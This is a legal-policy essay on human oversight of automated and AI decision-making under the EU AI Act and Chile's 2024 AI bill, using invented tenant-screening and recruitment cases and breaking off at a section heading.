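*Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) quotes a description of an AI tool Nevada planned for unemployment benefit rulings, which was meant to cut the work on each ruling from three hours to five minutes. The AI drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee signs it if he agrees. If he disagrees, he has to revise the document, and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The referee has the power to decide, but disagreeing brings him more work and some scrutiny from his employer.

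One problem is that lawmakers require a human without specifying the human's role. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish many possible roles, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the affected person's dignity and taking responsibility. Nevada's referee might catch a glaring error in five minutes. The clerk only takes responsibility, in the minimal sense that a manager will know whom to blame.

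Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the purposes of the existing European right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He argues that lawmakers should stop protecting human decisions as such and look for other ways to foster human agency, since humans in the loop can no longer achieve this alone.

Huq proposes a different replacement, a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system would not rely on flawed training data and would meet common industry performance standards. He prefers audits of the whole system to reviews of single cases, partly because reviews have drawbacks that their supporters overlook. Wealthier and better-informed people may be more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right. A reviewer who overturns a correct refusal gives away money that a needier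 applicant could have had. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses his proposal and suggests that public preferences for human decisions may weaken over time.

Audits do little for someone who has just received a wrong decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore argue for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to oversight of whole systems. Ober and Tasioulas propose reserving some decisions for people and letting AI make others, as long as those affected can opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. Such an appeal would let the applicant with the ramp make their case to a person, without the city having to pay a clerk to oversee a subtraction.

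Oversight can deliver the benefits claimed for it, but only if it is *meaningful human involvement*, which means review by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Data protection law already gives some people a claim to something like it. The clerk had the authority and, in principle, the information, but with two hundred files in his queue he probably did not have the time.

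### Whether an AI agent is a tool

A tool has no purposes of its own; its user chooses what it is for and is responsible for what it does. Ober and Tasioulas use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "intelligent tools, not colleagues". Beyond control, they also require that AI help people exercise valuable abilities at work and in politics, and not systematically replace them. On that view, a hospital that uses AI to rank patients is misusing it if doctors forget how to rank patients themselves, even if the AI works perfectly.

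AI agents are hard to describe as tools. An agent is a system that receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with other software, sometimes for hours without further instructions. Suppose the housing office tells an agent to clear its backlog of appeals by the evening. The agent requests bank records, decides which appeals look hopeless, drafts the replies and sends them. It chooses nearly everything except the goal. This makes it seem more like an employee than a hammer, although an employee can be held responsible and can resign.

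In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagined tools that work by themselves, and said that if shuttles could weave unaided, masters would need no slaves. He called the slave a living tool in the same discussion, and Ober and Tasioulas treat his defence of slavery as a warning to anyone who tries to build beings with abilities like ours in order to use them. If AI systems ever had interests of their own, it would no longer be harmless to call them tools.

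The AI Act defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", meaning some independence from human involvement, so EU legislators did not assume that tools are passive. This definition is compatible with the recital's call to respect the autonomy of persons if "developed and used as a tool" describes how people should organise their use of AI rather than what AI is. On this reading, an agent can count as a tool, provided that people set its goal, limit what it may access and send, and can stop it and undo what it did. For an agent that works for six hours, most of this control has to be in place before it starts. The housing office could let the agent sort and draft freely but hold every refusal until an official has read it. Letting the agent decide which appeals deserve a hearing would delegate part of the office's own job to it.

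### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly over how much of that job people should ever hand over. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to the report, some employees of Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, thought that humanity would eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) names two rivals who had spoken up for human control. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned of a loss of "agency and control".

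Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

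Amodei mainly distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete tasks. His view on the second is mixed, as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports. For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, he thinks more freedom for AI is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

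The distinction matches the reading of "tool" as a way of using AI, and it settles the easy cases. A car that chooses its own lane, for example, still lets the passenger choose the destination. But one of Amodei's three tasks is harder to classify. The Straits Times reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, which speeds up the development of the next model. Writing software is a task, but when AI does enough of it at a company that develops AI, it affects who controls the technology. That may be why Amodei wants a limit on it.

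The distinction between governing and performing a task is even harder to apply in public administration. In the housing office, setting the limit at 16,000 euros is governing, and comparing 19,000 euros with that limit is a task. Deciding whether a wheelchair ramp counts as hardship is somewhere in between. Huq observes that when a system applies an open standard to thousands of cases, its routine decisions can become rules themselves. An agent that decided every hardship claim in the city would soon define hardship there without a council vote, even though each decision alone was only a task.

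## What the principle commits a regulator to

A person turned down by software may ask a regulator to enforce the principle of human oversight. The regulator's obligations then depend on which of four commitments the law contains.

*Interpretation* commits a regulator to reading existing rules in light of the principle. If a rule requires "appropriate" oversight, for example, the regulator prefers a reading under which the people overseeing the system can change the result. *Guidance and standards* commit officials to telling companies in advance what the principle means in practice, such as how many cases one reviewer can sensibly handle in an hour. *Supervision* means inspectors use the principle to decide which companies to visit and what to ask them. *Punishment* means a company risks a fine or a ban for breaking the principle, even if it has broken no other rule.

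Lawmakers can choose interpretation, guidance, supervision or penalties without choosing the others. The EU committed itself mainly to interpretation, with some voluntary guidance. Chile's 2024 bill went further, to guidance and supervision, but set no penalty for breaking a principle that operators "must observe".

### What a recital can do

The EU's Court of Justice has limited the legal effect of recitals. In Casa Fleischhandels (1989), it held that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In Nilsson, it ruled that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from an article. In Deutsches Milch-Kontor (2005), it added that nobody can use a recital to give an article a meaning clearly contrary to its wording.

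Within these limits, the principle can still guide a regulator where the wording of an article is open. The AI Act, for example, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "authority". Suppose a bank's reviewers can change a credit decision only with a manager's signature, which managers rarely give. "Authority" might mean the right to propose changes or the power to make them. Recital 27 describes AI that humans can control, which is a good reason for the regulator to adopt the second reading.

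The Court relied on a recital in this way in SCHUFA, a data protection case decided in December 2023. It had to decide whether a German credit agency's automated score was itself a "decision", even though a bank formally granted or refused the loan. The Court held that the score was a decision if the bank drew strongly on it. To support this broad reading, it cited a recital that gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court could use the recital this way because the law already contained an article on automated decisions to interpret.

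A court can still treat Recital 27 of the EU AI Act as evidence of what legislators meant by the articles, because the label "non-binding" in the recital describes the expert group's principles. But a company would have a strong argument against deriving a general duty of oversight from it, because that would restore a provision the negotiators removed. Parliament had proposed a binding article with the same wording.

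An authority can fine a company only for breaching an article of the Act, not a recital. The fines are up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most of the duties the Act lists for operators, and up to 35 million euros or 7% for banned practices. An authority can still cite Recital 27 to explain why a bank's arrangements broke one of the operator duties.

### Voluntary codes and technical standards

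Article 95 of the AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage and facilitate codes of conduct. In these codes, companies can commit to applying some or all of the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, to systems that are not high-risk. A code can also cover any AI system and adopt elements of the 2019 ethics guidelines, with clear objectives and indicators to measure progress. A single company or a trade association can write one, with or without outside groups. The codes of practice for large general-purpose models are separate and come under another article.

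Article 95 requires officials to promote the codes, but no company has to sign one. Software companies that advertise savings from having no human staff have little reason to promise a human override. By August 2028, the Commission has to evaluate whether the codes work.

A company that signs a code may still be held to it. Under EU law on unfair commercial practices, a trader misleads consumers if it announces that it is bound by a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided this is likely to affect their choices. "A member of staff will review any refusal within five working days" could count as such a commitment, while "We aim to keep humans at the centre" would be too vague. A consumer authority could then act against a trader that broke its promise of a review, even if the AI Act did not require the trader to offer one.

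Technical standards have more force. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the coming Act, with human oversight as one of ten subjects. The Commission assesses each finished standard and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If it does, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may choose another method, but they then have to show that it meets those requirements.

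The Court of Justice held in James Elliott Construction (2016) that such standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them. A sentence about oversight in a technical standard can therefore carry more legal weight than the sentence in Recital 27. This helps only people who deal with high-risk systems, because the Commission asked for standards on the duties for those systems, including the Article 14 duty to make human oversight possible.

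### What Chilean officials would have to do

The last paragraph of Article 4 in Chile's 2024 bill requires the science ministry and the data protection agency to build the principles into their guidance, regulation and inspections. The text that the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia sent to Congress uses the mandatory "incorporarán" ("shall incorporate") and does not limit the duty to best efforts.

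The principle would probably mainly affect the ministry's regulation. Under Article 30, the ministry lists the high-risk systems and sets the minimum content of the rules that apply to them. If it decided that a hospital supervises its ranking system adequately when a manager receives a monthly report, a critic could object that the ministry had ignored the requirement of human control in Article 4(a). Chile's Comptroller General, who checks the legality of important decrees before they take effect, could then send the regulation back.

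The duty to issue guidance is looser because the bill sets no deadline or minimum content for it. The ministry could repeat the eight principles and claim to have complied. Public bodies must also follow any guidelines from the Digital Government Secretariat, whose powers the paragraph does not change. The data protection agency did not yet exist in May 2024; Congress created it later that year.

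Article 8(f) applies the principle to high-risk systems by requiring that trained people can supervise them. The aim is to prevent or minimise harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Developers must consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital ranking cancer patients with a tool meant for hip operations.

Article 8(f) is a rule about design. It requires that trained people be able to supervise the system, but it doesn't require anyone to assign a person to do it. A hospital that bought a well-designed system and left it to run unattended would seem to comply. Article 10 requires deployers to set up monitoring, which would reveal problems over time, but the hospital could still have no one able to correct a patient's ranking.

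Article 4(a) fills this gap because it covers how people use AI as well as how they develop it. The agency could therefore argue that Article 8(f) implies actual supervision, since a system is not under human control if nobody uses the capacity to supervise it. Chile's Civil Code supports this approach by letting courts use a law's context to clarify each of its parts. The hospital would answer that the drafters wrote "designed and developed" in one article and "developed and used" in another, and presumably chose the different wording deliberately. The agency's interpretation is reasonable, but a court may be reluctant to uphold a fine based on it.

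Smaller firms may face lighter standards under every rule in Article 8, including human supervision. The article allows standards to vary by type and size of operator, with particular attention to the needs of small and medium-sized firms. Under Chilean law, this group includes firms with annual sales of up to 100,000 *unidades de fomento*, an inflation-linked unit, or about four million US dollars in December 2026.

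A shorter manual would save a small company money with little effect on patients. Weaker supervision is harder to justify, because a wrong ranking does the same harm whether the software came from a start-up or a multinational. The bill sets no explicit minimum for the lighter standards, but Article 4 has no exception for company size, so the ministry would have to keep even a small firm's high-risk system under appropriate human control.

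### Which breaches the agency can fine

Article 24 of the bill sorts infringements into three classes, and Article 25 sets a maximum fine for each. The table converts the fines at the value of the monthly tax unit in December 2026.

| Infringement | Class | Maximum fine in monthly tax units | In US dollars, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting into service or using a system of unacceptable risk (Article 6) | Very serious | 20,000 | 1.4 million |
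| Breaking the rules for high-risk systems (Article 8) | Serious | 10,000 | 710,000 |
| Breaking the transparency duties for limited-risk systems (Article 11) | Minor | 5,000 | 350,000 |

Article 4 is not in the catalogue, but the agency could arguably fine a breach of it anyway. Article 19 gives the agency power to punish anyone who contravenes the law's provisions, and the opening of Article 25 provides for penalties for infringing "los preceptos de esta ley" (the precepts of this law). Article 4 is one of those precepts, and operators must observe it.

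This argument fails at the next step because every fine in Article 25 belongs to a class, and only Article 24 assigns breaches to classes. An official fining a company for breaking Article 4 alone could not tell whether the maximum was 5,000 units or 20,000. Chile's Constitution also forbids laws that penalize conduct they do not expressly describe, and the Constitutional Court has applied the principles of criminal law, with some flexibility, to administrative fines. A duty to respect "personal autonomy" describes conduct very loosely. Under the 2024 text, then, the agency cannot fine a company for breaching Article 4 alone.

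Several firmer duties are also missing from the catalogue of infringements. An operator who fails to withdraw a defective high-risk system, as Article 9 requires, commits no separate infringement, although the defect itself will usually breach Article 8. The same is true of the deployer's duty to monitor in Article 10. The drafters also made some mistakes with cross-references. Article 19 refers to "the sanctions established in Article 24", but these are in Article 25. Article 30 cites Article 10 for the rules on limited-risk systems, but Article 10 covers high-risk ones. The omission of Article 4 could be another oversight, but a company could rely on it either way.

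The agency can open a case over a breach in the catalogue, either on its own initiative or after a complaint. It must send the operator charges that name the rules broken, and the operator has fifteen working days to respond. The agency must give reasons for its decision and finish within six months. When it sets the fine, it considers how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, the operator's size and sales, and whether the operator limited the harm and cooperated. The operator can then challenge the decision in a court of appeals within fifteen days, and take the case to the Supreme Court after that.

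Congress had to consult the Supreme Court about this last stage because it affects the courts' powers. The judges replied in June 2024 with a broadly favourable report, Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024). They approved of the deadline, the choice of the courts of appeals and the power to suspend the agency's decision during a case. They would have preferred specialised administrative courts, and noted that Chile has about a hundred separate procedures for disputes of this kind.

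The judges suggested mostly procedural changes. They wanted claimants to have a choice of court and a chance to correct a defective claim, and they asked Congress to specify what kind of appeal the Supreme Court would hear. They also commented on Articles 28 and 29, which let a person harmed by an AI system sue the operator for compensation, an end to the harmful conduct, measures to stop it continuing, and publication of the judgment. The judges welcomed the faster "summary" procedure for these claims, but thought that all four requests seemed to depend on the operator being liable under civil law. They did not assess the principles in Article 4, so their approval shows that companies could challenge fines properly, but not whether the principle is workable.

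The revised text that Chile's Chamber of Deputies passed on 13 October 2025 kept the principle. Digital Policy Alert's *Chamber of Deputies passed Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems, including design requirements* describes the text as requiring designs that allow human control and monitoring. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) reports that the deputies cut the bill to 18 permanent articles and removed an expert council that would have proposed the list of high-risk systems.

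The evidence on whether the Chamber made breaches of the principles punishable is only indirect, but it suggests that the deputies did not. Amunátegui and colleagues argue that if Congress removes the risk categories, it must also remove the infringements and penalties, which implies that the penalties depend on the categories. When a Senate committee unanimously approved the bill in general terms in November 2026, CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reported fines of up to 20,000 units depending on severity, the same ceiling as in 2024. The Chamber could have made such breaches punishable by adding one line to the list of infringements, so this conclusion is less certain than the one about the 2024 text. Olmos and Rivera report that the government's substitute amendment would replace the whole arrangement and leave penalties to sectoral and general laws.

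### A chatbot that rejects tenants

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A letting agency uses a chatbot on its website to screen applicants for private flats. The chatbot asks when they want to move in, who will live with them, whether they have pets and why they are leaving their current home. It scores the answers and sends a refusal to anyone below a threshold. Staff see only the applicants who passed, and the software gives them no way to reopen a refusal. When one woman writes that she is leaving because of the noise, the chatbot classes this as a dispute with neighbours and rejects her.

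Under the EU's AI Act, her lawyer would first try to show that the system is high-risk. The list of high-risk uses does not include private letting, but it does include assessing people's creditworthiness, and a recital of the Act mentions housing as one of the services that depend on credit scores. If the chatbot had asked about her income and estimated whether she would pay the rent, the lawyer could have used that recital to argue for a broad reading of "creditworthiness", but the chatbot never asks about money.

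The agency still has to make sure applicants know they are dealing with a machine. If it does, and the chatbot uses no banned technique such as exploiting an applicant's disability, the refusal does not breach the Act and the authority has nothing to punish. Recital 27 describes almost exactly what is wrong, since no human can control the outcome, but there is no article on overrides for it to clarify. If the agency has signed an Article 95 code and advertised a human review, the woman can complain that it broke its promise. She may also have a claim under data protection law, or under discrimination law if the scoring disadvantages a protected group.

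Now suppose the letting agency is in Santiago, the 2024 bill is in force, and the ministry has not listed tenant screening as high-risk. Article 4(a) still applies to the letting agency as deployer and to the software company as provider. The agency might argue that it controls the system "appropriately" because it can remove the chatbot from its website at any time. This argument is weak because the owner of any software can stop using it, so the requirement would exclude almost nothing if that counted as control. A weekly check of the refusals would be a better defence, and a regulator could accept it as proportionate for a decision about a flat. This agency makes no such check, so it has probably broken Article 4(a).

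The woman counts as an "affected person" if losing the flat harmed her, so she can complain to the data protection agency. Its inspectors can demand the chatbot's scoring rules, question the staff and conclude that the letting agency broke the principle. The data protection agency can also publish guidance telling others to build in an override, but it cannot fine the letting agency for lacking one. The bill does not specify what the data protection agency can order when it upholds a complaint, and the duty to withdraw a defective system covers only high-risk systems.

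She might do better in a civil court. The president's message describes the claim in Article 28 as based on fault, and Chilean courts can treat the breach of a legal duty as fault in itself. The words "must observe" could therefore matter more to a judge hearing her claim than to the agency that supervises the market. She would still have to prove that the chatbot caused her a loss, which would be difficult with forty other applicants for the flat. If the Supreme Court's reading is right, she could not even obtain an order to change the system without first establishing liability.

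Under the Chilean text, the applicant can complain of a breach to a body that can investigate it, and she can bring a lawsuit with uncertain prospects. The AI Act gives her none of these options. Under either text, the principle alone does not require anyone to reopen her application.

### The Catholic University's criticism

Amunátegui and colleagues, two law professors and a mathematician at the Catholic University of Chile, criticised the revised bill in December 2025. They thought its ethical intentions were good but its design created uncertainty that would discourage local investment, without effectively protecting fundamental rights. In their view, the principles lack "contenido material" (substantive content), so nobody can tell what they mean in a particular case. They argue that principles no one has translated into workable rules do not help judges settle disputes and may even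 make existing law harder to interpret.

They also object to regulating AI as a single subject, which they compare to passing a framework law on electricity or mathematics. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one used in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They would amend the laws for each sector and let the courts deal with harm after it occurs. The law would presume that companies certified under international technical standards had taken due care. Public bodies would have to audit an AI system before using it to decide who receives benefits.

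The tenant's case supports much of this criticism. The letting agency could not have known in advance whether a weekly check was enough, and the tenant gained little from its mistake. The paper also relays a reasonable complaint that the data protection agency would receive broad new powers without a clear increase in its budget. A regulator with few inspectors is unlikely to start with a letting agency that it cannot fine.

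The science ministry had already argued that the bill requires no prior authorisation, and that operators of certain systems must meet requirements that depend on how they use those systems. This addresses the fear that companies would wait months for a permit, but it leaves "appropriately controlled" undefined.

A stronger defence of the bill is that a general principle gives officials a starting point when a harmful use appears that no sectoral regulator had planned for. The paper lists consumer relations, motor vehicles and medical devices as priorities for new rules, but not tenant screening, and consumer law may not cover someone who lets out a single flat. The speed of change in AI, which was the president's reason for preferring broad standards, also supports this defence. In addition, the last paragraph of Article 4 assigns two public bodies the task of supplying the missing content.

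The paper's own position seems to require some version of the principle. It says that AI should support human decisions without replacing human responsibility, and that the law should identify a responsible person or entity for each use. That is clearer than "appropriately controlled", but while it would tell the rejected tenant whom to blame, it would not give her an override either.

Their claim that the risk-based system offers no redress to people who suffer harm is also too strong for the 2024 text, which includes compensation in Article 28. The bill sets no fine for breaching the principle. This supports its defenders on uncertainty, because a company that misjudges the principle in good faith does not face a million-dollar penalty, but it weakens their case on rights, because deliberate breaches also go unfined.

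Congress could reduce both problems by allowing the regulator to order a specific correction and fine only those who disobey. The letting agency would then learn what it had to change before it risked a fine, and the woman could get her application reopened. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) quotes experts on the government's change of course in 2026 who described a similar challenge, which was to reduce bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected.

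## The EU duty to build systems that people can oversee

The letting agency's chatbot could reject tenants with no human override because it was not high-risk under the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint people who are able to do so. Both duties will apply from December 2027 to software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, which the Act lists as high-risk.

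Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill twelve warehouse supervisor posts, for which 900 people apply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. The software first parses the documents, extracting skills and work history from each CV and requirements from the job description. It then turns both into lists of numbers called vectors, and two vectors are close together when their texts have similar meanings. It scores each applicant by how well the two match, or has a language model recommend a score, and shortlists the highest scorers. A recruiter makes the final choice.

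One applicant has laid out her CV in two columns. The parser skips the column that lists her forklift licence and six years as a shift leader. The software ranks her 412th, and the recruiter looks at only the first fifty names.

The chain cannot avoid the high-risk rules by pointing out that a human does the hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover this case. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that a manager's signature on the final hire does not lower the risk class of software that ranks applications. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's reason is that a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports more narrowly that adding a person makes no difference if that person cannot overturn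 the output. The chain's argument fails on either reading, because the person who does the hiring never sees the ranking and so cannot correct it.

The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. But Pavlidis (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* that the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Software that evaluates nine hundred people's suitability for a job almost certainly profiles them.

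### What the provider must build

The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including a suitable interface, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "functional, relatively non-prescriptive standard", meaning that providers must achieve the result but can choose how. A screen with only names and scores would probably fall short, because the recruiter could not discover the missing column from it. If the screen also showed each CV beside the data extracted from it, she could see the problem in seconds.

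Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight therefore supplements good engineering, and a provider that knew its parser failed on two-column CVs could hardly leave the fault for recruiters to find. The provider should also expect some busy employers to misuse the system by treating the shortlist as final and automatically rejecting everyone else.

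Badly arranged oversight is also a risk. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts twelve requirements in Article 14 and derives risks from them, including an unsuitable interface and overseers who lack the skill or knowledge to understand the system.

Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the recruitment software might show a warning whenever the parser extracts only a few words from a long CV. The provider might also instruct the employer to have a second recruiter read some of the low-ranked applications.

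Providers have a commercial reason to prefer instructions to new features, because instructions cost them less. But Recital 73 of the EU AI Act recommends, where appropriate, built-in limits that the system cannot override.

The fourth paragraph lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Overseers need to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for unexpected behaviour. The provider could publish the parser's error rate for different CV layouts and show recruiters a weekly chart of scores. A sudden drop in the scores might be a sign of a fault.

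The wording of Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A recruiter can know about this tendency and still follow the system's ranking. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes one such failure as something the provision "anticipates and cannot prevent". In its non-binding guide to Article 14, the Spanish agency AESIA (2025) recommends that providers add a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, so that deployers can check whether their staff notice them. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a deliberate mistake in a live system could affect a real decision.

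*Interpret the output.* In this software, a score of 61 out of 100 measures how closely two texts match, not the applicant's chance of doing the job well. AESIA suggests counterfactual explanations, which tell the user what would have changed the result. If the screen showed that a forklift licence would have raised the score to 88, a recruiter reading the CV would see the mistake. Punzi and colleagues note that older methods based on keyword overlap are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning, so a provider that switches to a language model may have to work harder on explanations.

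The recruiter must be able to disregard the ranking, override it by moving the applicant from 412th place onto the shortlist, or reverse a rejection. Reversing a rejection is only useful if the post is still open, so a provider whose software sends rejections automatically should probably build in a delay.

Overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. In a factory, this may mean that a machine's arm stops moving, while the recruitment software should lose no applications and send no rejections during the pause.

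### Two people for a biometric match

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, typically from a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a football stadium lawfully scans faces at the gates to find banned fans. If the system flags a man, two people must compare the images and agree before the stadium turns him away. Recital 73 justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It is also meant to keep the burden low: the two people can work for different organisations, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

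AESIA's guide could mislead the stadium into thinking that it needs no second reviewer. The guide describes identification as a search through a whole population, and uses "biometric recognition" for comparison with a limited group chosen in advance, such as a list of banned fans. But the Act's definition of identification refers only to people's biometric data "stored in a database" and does not specify the database's size.

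The two-person rule applies to law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception removes the second reviewer where a mistake may do the most damage. Even if no second person checks the match, Article 26 forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded footage.

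### What the employer must arrange

The main duty in the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and "support". In the supermarket chain, an overseer is competent if she knows what a warehouse supervisor does, and trained if she knows how the software reads CVs and where it fails. She has authority if she can add someone to the shortlist herself.

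"Support" is the vaguest of these terms, but it should include time. Reading 900 applications at three minutes each takes 45 hours, so if the chain gives its recruiter one afternoon, she cannot read them all, however well trained she is. Article 26 preserves the chain's freedom to organise its own staff and resources when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The chain can therefore choose between one full-time reviewer and three part-time ones, but this freedom is a weak justification for giving none of them enough time.

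The chain must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must keep the data relevant. If its job description demands ten years' experience for work that needs two, the ranking will be wrong even if the parser makes no mistakes. If the chain has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using the system. It must tell applicants that it uses the system on them. If it will also use the system on its own staff, for example in internal promotions, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand. An adviser writing for the privacy association IAPP has found that many deployers treat these duties as "the vendor's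 job".

### What an inspector could ask to see

Before selling a system, the provider needs instructions for use and technical documentation that covers the system's oversight measures. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists further duties, including a conformity assessment, a signed declaration, CE marking and registration. For recruitment software, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an official might not examine the oversight measures until after the system is on the market.

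The documents may also have gaps. Punzi and colleagues developed a checklist for recruitment software with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, concentrating on the hardest case, in which the provider builds its product on another company's language model. The provider is responsible for the finished system but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The employer then has less information for overseeing the system, and the applicant bears the consequences.

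The table gives examples of evidence that an inspector could reasonably request. Article 14 does not list these items itself.

| Overseer's ability | Evidence from the provider | Evidence from the supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Error rates for different CV layouts | Training records; notes on faults that staff reported |
| Resist automation bias | Results of tests with planted errors | Its own recruiters' results in such a test |
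| Interpret | Trials of the explanation screen with real users | A recruiter's explanation of a past score |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A demonstration of each function | Logs of changed rankings; a list of who may change them |
| Stop | The record of a test shutdown | The name of the person who can order a stop, and a plan for pending applications |

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes similar checks, such as confirming that a person can take control at any time and that the system records its actions and decisions. AESIA lists 32 documents that providers and deployers could prepare. Most are requirement documents, manuals and governance plans, and only one deals with the forced-error mode, so an inspector could receive them all without learning whether any recruiter had ever corrected a ranking.

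Logging both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, as AESIA advises, would produce better evidence. If the logs record no changes by recruiters to 20,000 rankings, the software may be excellent, or the recruiters may not be checking its output. The inspector could find out which by reading some of the rejected CVs.

### How often, how fast and how well

Article 14 does not require the recruiter to look at every application. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the article requires that a human can override the system but does not require one to be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) goes further and argues that an overseer is by definition someone who can intervene without being involved in every decision, known as a human on the loop.

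AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even when there are many decisions, because a correction may come too late to undo the harm. In its example of software that proposes welfare payments, an official has to validate each one. The wording of Article 14 fits the view in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* better, since it requires that a person be able to override the system "in any particular situation", not that a person decide every case. AESIA's advice is still sensible where mistakes are hard to reverse and the number of cases is manageable.

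Checking a random sample is a common compromise, but it does little for any one applicant. Suppose the parser has misread eight or nine (1%) of the 850 CVs outside the shortlist, and the recruiter reads a random 5% of the 850. She has about a one-in-three chance of finding any of the misread CVs, and a one-in-twenty chance of reading the CV of the woman in 412th place. A warning when the parser extracts unusually little text from a CV would probably lead the recruiter to hers sooner.

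The Act sets no time limit for intervention either. The recruiter can work at her own pace as long as the software holds the rejections, but some systems act faster than a person can follow. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the abilities listed in Article 14 assume a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people do part of the overseeing before an agent acts. It argues that the word "effectively" obliges providers to design for this if stepping in afterwards is not effective enough. This reading is reasonable, but Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, so advance planning cannot replace a way to stop it.

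The Act also does not define how well an overseer must perform. If recruiters catch fourteen of twenty planted errors, an inspector has no pass mark to compare this with. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap and easy to repeat, with experiments that measure whether people catch errors. It also raises questions the law leaves open, including what skills overseers need, how long their shifts can be and how often the arrangement should be retested. Experiments are the better test of effectiveness because people readily follow a machine's output, but a small provider may struggle to pay for them.

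Member states could settle some of this for workplaces. Article 2(11) of the Act allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI (marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A union could perhaps negotiate a limit on how many applications a recruiter has to review in an hour.

### What the draft standard may settle

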